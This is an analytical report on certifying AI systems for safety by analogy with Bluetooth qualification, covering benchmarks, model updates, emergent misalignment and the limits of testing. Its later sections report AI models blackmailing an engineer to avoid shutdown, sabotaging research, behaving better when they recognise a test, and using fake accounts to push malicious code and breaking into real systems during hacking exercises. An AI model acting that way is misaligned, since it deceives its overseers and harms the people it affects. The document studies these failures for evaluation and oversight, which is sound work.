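Garbelini and colleagues wrote that BrakTooth, like SweynTooth before it, showed that Bluetooth certification lacked basic security tests. They also noted that the specification's own test mode exercises only a few of the procedures that control a connection, and that chip makers had to use the researchers' equipment to reproduce the faults.

The SIG has changed its tests in response to at least one security flaw. In 2019 researchers showed that an attacker could make two devices agree on an encryption key short enough to guess. This flaw, known as KNOB, was in the specification itself. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Security*, the SIG revised the specification to recommend keys of at least seven bytes and committed to testing for this during qualification.

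The SIG's response to SweynTooth is harder to trace. It asked the researchers to change their logo, which combined the runes for B and S, because the logo might dilute its trademarks, and they drew a new one. In April 2020, two months after the first disclosure, the SIG issued the first version of its security guide. In the current version, it advises manufacturers to test their security features and to take particular care with code that handles data from outside, but qualification does not require them to do so.

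It is unclear whether the SIG also added qualification tests because of SweynTooth. At least one of its test suites, for the interface between a device's radio controller and the rest of its Bluetooth software, has a separate group of tests for invalid behaviour. But the researchers' results suggest that such tests covered too few of the possible bad messages.

Woolley describes the SIG's security response programme as a way to report flaws in the specifications, and the SIG leaves members to secure their own products. An AI certifying body couldn't divide responsibility as clearly, because buyers would expect a safety label to cover faults in the system itself, regardless of whose document they were missing from.

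### Testing an AI system with a hazard benchmark

A hazard benchmark is a set of prompts that invite a system to give harmful answers, with rules for judging the answers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a prominent example. Its first version, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons capable of mass killing. MLCommons tests each system with 12,000 secret prompts, and other AI models judge whether the answers break its written guidelines. AILuminate therefore has everything needed to judge whether a system conforms, although the judging models can make mistakes.

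There are five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". A system is "Excellent" if it gives unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts (fewer than 12 out of 12,000). The other grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons built from two fairly small models that anyone can download. A system is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference.

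Suppose the reference gave unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts, or 240. A system that gave 360 would still be graded "Good". A school choosing a homework assistant probably wouldn't guess this from the grade. In the first results, no system was graded "Excellent", and OpenAI's GPT-4o was among those graded "Good". Those systems are now far behind the best current ones, so their grades are of little use in judging what people use today.

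The first version also sent only one prompt per conversation, so it could miss failures that depend on what came before. Some of the worst SweynTooth flaws appeared only when a correct message arrived at the wrong moment. An AI system might likewise refuse a dangerous question at the start of a conversation but answer it after 20 friendly exchanges. An agent can also do harm through a series of actions that each look innocent.

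A certifying body could borrow the SweynTooth method to test AI systems. A program would vary the prompts and their order, and repeat the kinds of change that produced worse answers. It would probably find failures that a fixed list misses. But two systems would then face different tests, so buyers couldn't compare their scores directly. The body could therefore base the published score on a fixed set of prompts, and require developers to fix any serious failures the program finds before they receive the label.

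### Testing it against its developer's own rules

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. A certifying body could test whether a model follows its developer's document, so the body would not have to define safety for the whole industry.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, shows the difficulty. It relies largely on explaining its reasons and on the model's judgment, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A laboratory can test a firm rule against helping to build a biological weapon much as it would test a Bluetooth requirement, but most of the document doesn't consist of rules that can be tested this way.

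A user who asks how many painkillers would be dangerous might be a nurse, a worried parent or someone considering suicide, and a sensible answer depends on clues in the rest of the conversation. If a developer's document tells the model to use good judgment, a tester has no single expected output to check against. The Bluetooth specification's short section on malformed messages had the same problem, but there the researchers wanted more detail. An AI developer may leave out the detail deliberately, because a list of rules can't cover every situation and a model that understands the reasons behind the rules may handle an unlisted one better.

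A certifying body that insisted on easily tested rules might therefore push developers towards documents that produce worse behaviour. It could instead have several trained reviewers judge each answer against the document, and pass the answer only if most of them find that it complies. The body should publish how often the reviewers disagree. Their verdicts would be less exact than Bluetooth verdicts, but still useful if different panels reached similar results.

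The larger problem is that the developer writes the standard. A company whose model failed could relax its standard and apply again. The certifying body could require every standard to meet a common minimum, but its members would have to agree on how a model should discuss drugs, sex, politics and medicine with users in many different countries. They might settle for the few prohibitions they already shared.

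### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The label could also certify that a system can't do certain very dangerous things. Testers would try to use it for specified tasks, such as guiding someone without scientific training through the production of a dangerous virus, or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The body would set a limit in advance on how much help a system could give, and a system that exceeded it would fail.

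This would be a clearer pass rule than asking for good judgment, and it would address the harms that most worry governments. But weak models would pass most easily. A small, unreliable model that gives bad medical advice could get the label because it is too incompetent to help a terrorist, while a far more careful and capable model could fail.

As models improve, fewer frontier systems will lack the dangerous ability being tested. For a system that has it to pass, its developer will have to show that safeguards, such as filters and checks on users, prevent people from using that ability. The laboratory would then be testing the safeguards more than the model, and anyone who runs a downloadable model may be able to remove its safeguards.

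### What the label could truthfully say

Each kind of test supports a true sentence, and each sentence invites a false conclusion. The figures and dates below are invented.

| Test | What the label could truthfully say | What a buyer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard benchmark | "In March 2027, this system gave unacceptable answers to 9 of 12,000 test prompts about 12 listed hazards." | Fewer than one in a thousand of its answers to me will be harmful. |
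| Developer's own rules | "Reviewers judged that 96% of this system's answers in 2,000 test conversations followed its developer's published rules." | The rules are good ones, and every labelled system follows the same rules. |
| Dangerous capabilities | "In four weeks, testers could not get this system to give significant help with the five dangerous tasks listed here." | It is safe for my child, my patients or my company's data. |

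Supporters of a narrow label could reply that people can use a limited statement without mistaking it for a general guarantee. The Bluetooth name is useful even though it doesn't cover sound quality or battery life. A hospital's purchasing department could read the statement, ask for the full report and run its own tests on the medical questions the label doesn't cover. Developers would also have to run the label's tests and fix the worst failures before they could publish a good result.

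This is persuasive for professional buyers, who have the time and a reason to read the details. Most other people would see only a logo. Most people in FCA's survey took "Bluetooth" for a generic term, which suggests that many don't connect even a famous mark with its owner's rules. The word "safety" would make misunderstanding more likely, because people already have their own idea of what it means.

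Before launching its label, the certifying body could show several versions to a few hundred people and ask whether they would expect the labelled system to give sound medical advice, keep their data private or refuse to help a criminal. If many of them expected something that the tests didn't cover, the body could change the wording and try again. It might end up dropping "safe" and using something like "Tested on 12 hazards, March 2027". Developers would probably pay less for that label, since the word "safe" is valuable to them partly because buyers read more into it than the tests can support.

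## Whether an updated model is still the certified one

A label that reads "Tested on 12 hazards, March 2027" may mislead buyers by June if the developer has since changed the system. The sixth premise is that the system people use has not changed in any way that matters for safety since the laboratory tested it. This is mostly true for Bluetooth, because makers seldom change the radio in finished earbuds, and an engineer can usually tell what a change will affect. But developers change AI systems often, and researchers have found that training a model on one narrow subject can alter its behavior on many others.

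### What the SIG requires after a change

The Bluetooth SIG first asks whether a change affects the qualified Design. A brand can change a product's shape, its other radios or any feature unrelated to Bluetooth without Bluetooth tests, as long as the Design stays the same.

If a member modifies the Design itself in a way that changes the features declared on the feature form, it must run every mandatory test in the plan that the SIG's software generates for the new and modified layers. If the form stays the same, for instance because the member has only corrected an error in how the chip handles a lost connection, the member uses "good engineering practices" to work out which mandatory tests the change affects, repeats those tests, and may reuse its old results for the rest. Nordic Semiconductor gives its customers the same instruction. Under an earlier version of the programme, members could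 consult Bluetooth SIG's *Product Change Checklist* to see what testing a change required.

These rules depend on an engineer being able to tell which tests a change could affect. That is reasonable for a standard built in separate layers, where a new audio function should not alter the strength of the radio signal. But the SIG doesn't rely on this completely. If a member modifies a core layer, the test plan can also include interoperability tests for functions built on it, even if the member hasn't changed those functions.

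### What can change in an AI system

An AI system has more parts that can change than a Bluetooth Design, and several companies may be changing them at once.

| Part | Example of a change | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on newer data or on users' ratings | Developer |
| System instructions (text the model receives before the user's message) | A new sentence telling the model to be warmer | Developer or deployer |
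| Filters | A looser rule on medical questions | Developer or deployer |
| Tools | Access to email or payments | Deployer or user |
| Memory | Use of notes from earlier conversations | Developer, though the notes differ for each user |
| Routing | Sending easy questions to a cheaper model | Developer |
| Fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model on a small set of examples) | Training on a company's own customer records | Deployer |

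The certifying body would have to decide which of these parts make up the certified system. If the certificate covered only the weights, a developer could remove every filter and keep the label. Adding a single word to the instructions would invalidate a certificate that covered everything. Some parts also change constantly. Two users with different stored memories are using slightly different systems, and a search tool finds different pages every day.

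A workable certificate could fix the exact weights, instructions, filters, routing rules and list of tools, but only the operating rules for memory and search. The body could record a digital fingerprint of the fixed parts, a short code that changes if anything in the files changes. An evaluator working inside the company could then check that the system in use was the certified one. Outsiders couldn't check this, because they see only a hosted model's answers.

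A fingerprint can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. To find that out, the body would need either to repeat all its tests or to work out which tests the change affects and repeat only those, as Bluetooth engineers do.

### Models that learned one bad habit and acquired others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

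Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers with GPT-4o's help. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set, then asked every copy 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. They counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

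The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, while every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment. Asked for ten ways to make money fast, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice, which a person checking the training data is less likely to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

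An engineer following the SIG's rules would have seen that this change concerned cars, repeated the tests about cars, and kept the old results for the tests on crime.

Other teams have found the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite a team whose 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, though almost all its answers still made sense. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of its answers were acceptable. Questions about safety and harm led to the most bad answers, but questions about everyday relationships and the model's outlook also led to some.

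### Why the effect is hard to predict

Fine-tuning on harmful advice does not always make a model significantly misaligned. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on data that was half harmful advice and half ordinary conversations, and only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%. A deployer that fine-tunes on a sensible mixture of data may therefore face much less risk than the original experiments suggest.

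In the largest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data, and expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. The models differed greatly, with an average of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

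The scores at both extremes may be misleading. Ministral also became less capable, which may have raised its score. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method adjusted only part of it, so the model may be less robust than its score suggests. The two newest models were the least affected, but size made no clear difference, and the team ran each fine-tuning only once. A certifying body therefore couldn't yet infer from a model's age or size that updates to it were safe.

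The same experiments show that a short general test is a poor way to check an update. Most research on emergent misalignment measures a model's behaviour only by the share of bad answers it gives to eight standard questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on that measure even though their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. An updated model could therefore match the certified version's score on the eight questions while lying far more often.

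A good explanation of the effect would help testers choose which tests to repeat. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made one feature much more active. This feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies made such answers less frequent.

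They think a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains and cynics, from the text it first trains on. Drawing on such a character makes wrong advice about cars easier to produce, so they think fine-tuning on that advice strengthens the character, which then affects answers about everything else. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support this account with four downloadable models. By strengthening single features, they got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Other researchers think the model infers a harmful intention from the data, or that the training process is the cause. Domingues and colleagues point out that each group has used different models and data, so nobody can yet say which explanation is right.

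Developers may get better at predicting an update's effects before that dispute ends. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how it will score on particular questions afterwards. If this becomes reliable, "good engineering practices" could have a definite meaning for AI, because a developer could calculate which tests an update was likely to affect.

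Internal measurements might also catch problems that ordinary tests miss. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones in the training data, the toxic persona feature rose noticeably at only 5% wrong answers. The 44 questions detected no misalignment at that level, but misalignment became visible at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A certifying body with access to the model could measure such features before and after each update and order a full set of tests if one rose. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of fault to look for, and they compared models that differed only by a brief fine-tuning. They caution that unknown faults and longer training may need other methods.

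In the cases studied, the damage was easy to repair. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. The repair is good news for developers, but it is also a second case of training on one subject changing behaviour on others.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

These experiments mostly used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar problem with an ordinary update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI expected to be an improvement and released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

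The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of memory, and training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It initially assessed that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate test results for each part, of the kind a Bluetooth member may reuse, would not have revealed this.

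OpenAI also tested the combined version before release. The results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company released it. A certifying body that repeated every test after every update would have renewed the label too, unless it had also tested for sycophancy or given more weight to the testers' unease. OpenAI has since said it will add such a test and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

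The repair would also have caused trouble for a strict certifier. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people used the faulty update, the same update with new instructions, and the old version again. If every change ended the certificate, OpenAI would have had to choose on Sunday night between keeping its label and helping its users.

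A sensible certification body would let a developer return to an earlier certified version without new tests. It would therefore have to keep each old certificate valid for a time after an update, and cancel it early only if someone found a serious fault in that version.

### When updates arrive faster than test results

Suppose a developer releases a new version every four weeks and the laboratory needs six weeks to test each one. If the developer releases each version as soon as it is ready, the version in use never has a label, because it is replaced two weeks before its test results arrive. If testing takes two weeks instead, each version has a label for the last two of its four weeks in use.

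The developer could instead hold back each version until it has passed certification. The label would then always be accurate, but users would get every improvement late, including fixes for dangerous faults.

| Length of the tests | Time the version in use has a label, if release comes first | Delay to every fix, if the label comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | None | Six weeks |
| Two weeks | 50% | Two weeks |
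| One day | 96% | One day |

Waiting would also require more laboratory capacity. With six-week tests and a new version every four weeks, the laboratory would often be testing two versions at once. If it could test only one at a time, it would fall two weeks further behind with each version and have to start skipping some.

The four-week interval is an assumption, and real intervals vary. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, if testing took six weeks, the version in use would lack a label about 60% of the time. The count leaves out smaller changes, such as the new instructions that Sunday night. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A certifying body would therefore have to require notice of every change, however small it looked to the developer.

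### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Regulators of other products have faced the same choice between slow fixes and outdated certificates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get approval for some changes before making them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the current procedure.

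The maker submits the device with a plan that describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs might get permission to retrain it on pictures from a new camera, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the cancers in a separate set of test images.

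In its December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommended that the plan contain a small number of specific changes, each linked to its own test with a pass mark set in advance. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and a maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

An FDA rule limits gradual drift. Makers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA compares the new one with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An AI certifying body would similarly need to compare each update with the version it originally certified. Suppose it instead allowed each update to be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the version before it. A system that gave unacceptable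 answers to 0.5% of test prompts when certified could reach 1.8% after 13 updates, or one year, without any update having failed.

The rest of the FDA's method suits frontier AI less well. A skin cancer program performs one task, so its maker can name a change and the test that would detect a bad result. A general assistant has no narrow intended use to stay within, and a developer that wants to make it more helpful can't link that change to one test, as the GPT-4o update showed.

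In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper doesn't set or propose policy. Lawyers' summaries of it point to the problem of one company building on another's model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a device may change because somebody updates the model underneath it. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* says monitoring may have to cover that underlying model as well as the device maker's own.

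According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper also includes questions about master files for these underlying models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information once, so that several device makers can refer to it in their applications, much as Bluetooth brands refer to a chip maker's Design number. These ideas have no track record yet. After the paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

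### Encryption and European law: how much has changed?

FIPS 140 is the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. Each certificate names the exact versions it covers, so if the maker changes a module, the new version is not covered until the validation programme accepts the change.

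The programme requires more testing for larger changes. Under its guidance for FIPS 140-2, the 2001 edition of the standard, a maker could repeat only some of the tests if it had changed less than 30% of the module's security-relevant features. Larger changes required full testing, while fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities went through a quicker process. Validation has still often taken many months, so agencies have sometimes had to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. OpenAI would have faced the same choice in April 2025.

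The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act. As with the FDA's plans, changes that the provider described and had assessed at the start do not count. A company that substantially modifies another's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The Act originally set most of these rules to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

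Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A safety label shouldn't rely on such thresholds, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training, and a developer could truthfully report that the only feature changed was advice about cars. Both the European threshold and the 30% rule would treat this as a small change. These thresholds are still convenient for deciding who is responsible or how much paperwork to demand.

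### A label that could keep up

Testing a Bluetooth radio takes laboratory equipment and a physical device, but a computer can send an AI model thousands of prompts and grade the answers within hours. The certifying body can therefore repeat all tests of this kind after every update, without first working out what the update affected. It should use new prompts each time, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass the old ones.

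Automatic testing could have covered OpenAI's new instructions within a day. It would not replace slower tests, such as experts spending weeks trying to get help with a biological weapon. The body could require those slower tests again whenever the developer changes the weights or adds a powerful tool, and at least once a year. Between expert tests, the label could carry two dates so that buyers would see which evidence was out of date: "Passed automatic tests on 3 June 2027. Experts last tested an earlier version in March 2027."

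A certificate that lasts a year is of little use for a system that changes every month, but expiry dates can help when an unchanged system becomes less safe because people have discovered new ways to get round its safeguards. The SIG makes little allowance for this problem. A member that reuses an unmodified layer may generally keep the test list from when the layer first qualified, even if the SIG has since added tests. A body that issues safety labels should require old systems to pass new tests when their certificates expire.

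The body could approve a few routine changes in advance, such as tightening a filter, correcting a date in the instructions or replacing a search tool with an equivalent one, as long as automatic tests still gave results close to those of the original certified version. Even a stricter filter could do harm, for instance by blocking advice to someone who has taken an overdose, so the tests would have to check for excessive refusals as well as dangerous answers. New weights should not qualify for advance approval while nobody can reliably predict what retraining will affect.

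A developer should be able to release an urgent repair immediately and keep a label that reads "Changed since testing" until the automatic test results arrive. The body could remove the label if the developer missed a deadline of, say, two days, or used this exception for changes that weren't urgent.

A deployer that fine-tunes a certified model has made a new system, and should lose the label until its version passes the tests. This rule is stricter than the one for deployers that use the model unchanged, but the added burden could be modest. Deployers usually fine-tune hosted models on the developer's computers, so the developer could run the automatic tests on each fine-tuned copy before handing it over, which would delay a deployer with harmless training data by a few hours.

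Downloadable models are easier to identify because the weights in a published file don't change, and anyone with a copy can compare its fingerprint with the one on the certificate. But anyone can also fine-tune a copy, which makes these models harder to track. The fingerprint will then show only that the copy differs from the certified model, and the certifying body won't know how it behaves unless its new owner submits it for testing.

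## What passing tests says about situations the tests did not contain

The seventh premise is that test results predict behaviour in use, including in novel settings. Bluetooth certification relies little on this premise, because a radio chip in use exchanges the same kinds of message that its tests contained. A frontier AI system, by contrast, may write a eulogy and then reorganise a company's accounts. Even if it never changed after its tests, its users would soon ask it things that no tester had thought of. A long run of passes is evidence that the system rarely fails on requests like those in the tests, but it is much weaker evidence about other requests.

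### How much 10,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a laboratory sends a system 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers. The system may never give harmful answers, or it may give them so rarely that the laboratory happened not to see any.

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer. One prompt then passes with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

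(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could pass every test and still fail 30,000 times a day.

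| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The true number of failures may be far below these limits. But one failure in the run raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After 10,000 tests, that is about 47,000 failures a day.

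If an AI system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely should give about even odds that its next 10,000 conversations will also be free of failures. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches that number in less than nine seconds.

Running thirty million tests may be feasible for short prompts. At one cent each, they would cost $300,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Tests of agents would be much harder to afford, because a single task can take hours. At $10 each, thirty million would cost $300 million.

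Grading is also a problem at this scale. People can't read 30 million answers, so another AI model has to grade them. If that model detects only half of the harmful answers, a run with no detected failures is consistent with a failure rate as high as 6/n, instead of 3/n. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, somebody has to review 30,000 false alarms.

### What aviation engineers learned about testing software

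Engineers who build aircraft controls faced these numbers decades ago. Some safety-critical systems must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in any hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their work on the subject. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets it. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than three centuries.

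Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to quantify reliability without excessive testing and found none that worked. One candidate, the reliability growth model, estimates future failures from how quickly testers stop finding faults, but it still required excessive testing.

Another approach was to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that a fault in one would not bring down the whole system. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 cases, and the failures were unrelated, they would fail together only once in 100 million cases. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot confirm that failures this rare are unrelated.

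AI developers rely on similar reasoning when they place a filter behind a model. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the filter misses one harmful answer in 10,000. A laboratory should test the two together rather than multiply these rates, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the filter for the same reason. In that case, the filter adds little protection.

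Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), also considered evidence other than testing, such as a system's structure and the quality of its engineering. Combining several kinds of evidence seemed to let engineers justify stronger claims, but not a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

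Modest levels of reliability would be enough for many AI products. If a homework assistant gives a rude answer once in 10,000 conversations, few schools will mind, and a laboratory can test for that rate in a day. Testing is harder for harms that should almost never happen, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and these are the harms that governments most want a safety label to cover.

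### Why real conversations differ from test prompts

The rule of three works only if the laboratory draws its prompts at random from the conversations people will have with the system. No laboratory can do this for a system that hasn't been released. Laboratories instead write prompts, or have a model write them, and many are variations on one another. If a laboratory makes 10,000 prompts by rewording 50 questions, it has run something closer to 50 tests than to 10,000, and even if the system passes all 50, its failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

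A developer could fairly object that test prompts are much nastier than ordinary requests. If only one conversation in 1,000 resembles them, and the other 999 are known to be harmless, the limit of 30,000 failures a day falls to 30. But OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because of flattery that appeared in ordinary chats, which nobody had thought of as dangerous.

People can also start using AI systems in new ways. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how this happened with the company's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations with a user. That was enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but not once the models worked as agents with tools. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the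 safety training did not cover these situations, so the models drew on what they had learned from their original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

Even a new name can change how a model behaves. In a scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when it was called something other than Claude. Deployers routinely rename their assistants, so a laboratory that tested the model only under its original name could see misbehavior less often than the deployers' customers would.

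The calculation also assumes that users don't go looking for failures. SweynTooth found flaws in certified Bluetooth chips by sending messages that ordinary devices never send, and people attack AI systems in a similar way. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a system's safeguards. A laboratory that tries 10,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of finding one. An attacker who automates a million tries has a 63% chance, and can then reuse the successful prompt and post it online, so that the failure rate depends on how many people have read the post.

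### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave better than it would elsewhere, whereas a radio chip behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can distinguish tests from real use, using about 1,000 examples of the two. Given one of each, the best model they tried, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People did better, at about 92%. Current models are far more capable, so they can probably recognize tests more reliably.

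AI models can recognise a test more easily when asked whether they are in one than when unprompted. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. It may have suspected a test in more of them without saying so.

If a model recognised a random 90% of the tests as tests and behaved well in all of those, only 1,000 of 10,000 tests would give useful information, and the limit would rise from 30,000 failures a day to 300,000. A certifying body could make up for that by running ten times as many tests. But the recognised tests are unlikely to be random, because the most dramatic scenarios, in which a model could do the most harm, are probably also the easiest to recognise. Running more of those would not help.

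A recent dispute shows why this matters for a verdict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

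Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. Buyers can expect at least part of the improvement to carry over to real use if training caused it, but they can infer very little from the good result if the models recognised the test. A certifying body would see the same score in either case. The number of runs was also small, and even 43 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 7%.

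Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' computer systems during hacking exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Training or testing models on many staged emergencies may therefore create a second risk, that a model will treat a real emergency as another exercise.

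### Training to the test

The Bluetooth SIG publishes its tests, so a chip maker can design a chip to pass all of them. Designing for the tests makes the chip better, because a chip that answers a test message correctly will also answer the same message correctly when a phone sends it.

An AI developer that works hard to pass a test may end up with a model that does better on that test than in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues measured this gap. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of the model on different datasets, measuring the size of each in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

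| Training data | Size in tokens | Bad behaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which an AI avoids the bad option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

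Training on scenarios similar to those in the test nearly eliminated the bad behaviour there, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Anthropic had used this kind of training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it sold. Sonnet 4.5 and the later Claude Opus 4.5 both almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A certifying body that relied on the blackmail test would have given both models the same label.

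Keeping the exact prompts secret would not have prevented this, because Claude wrote new training scenarios with a structure similar to the test's. To do the same, a developer needs to know only what kind of scenario the test contains.

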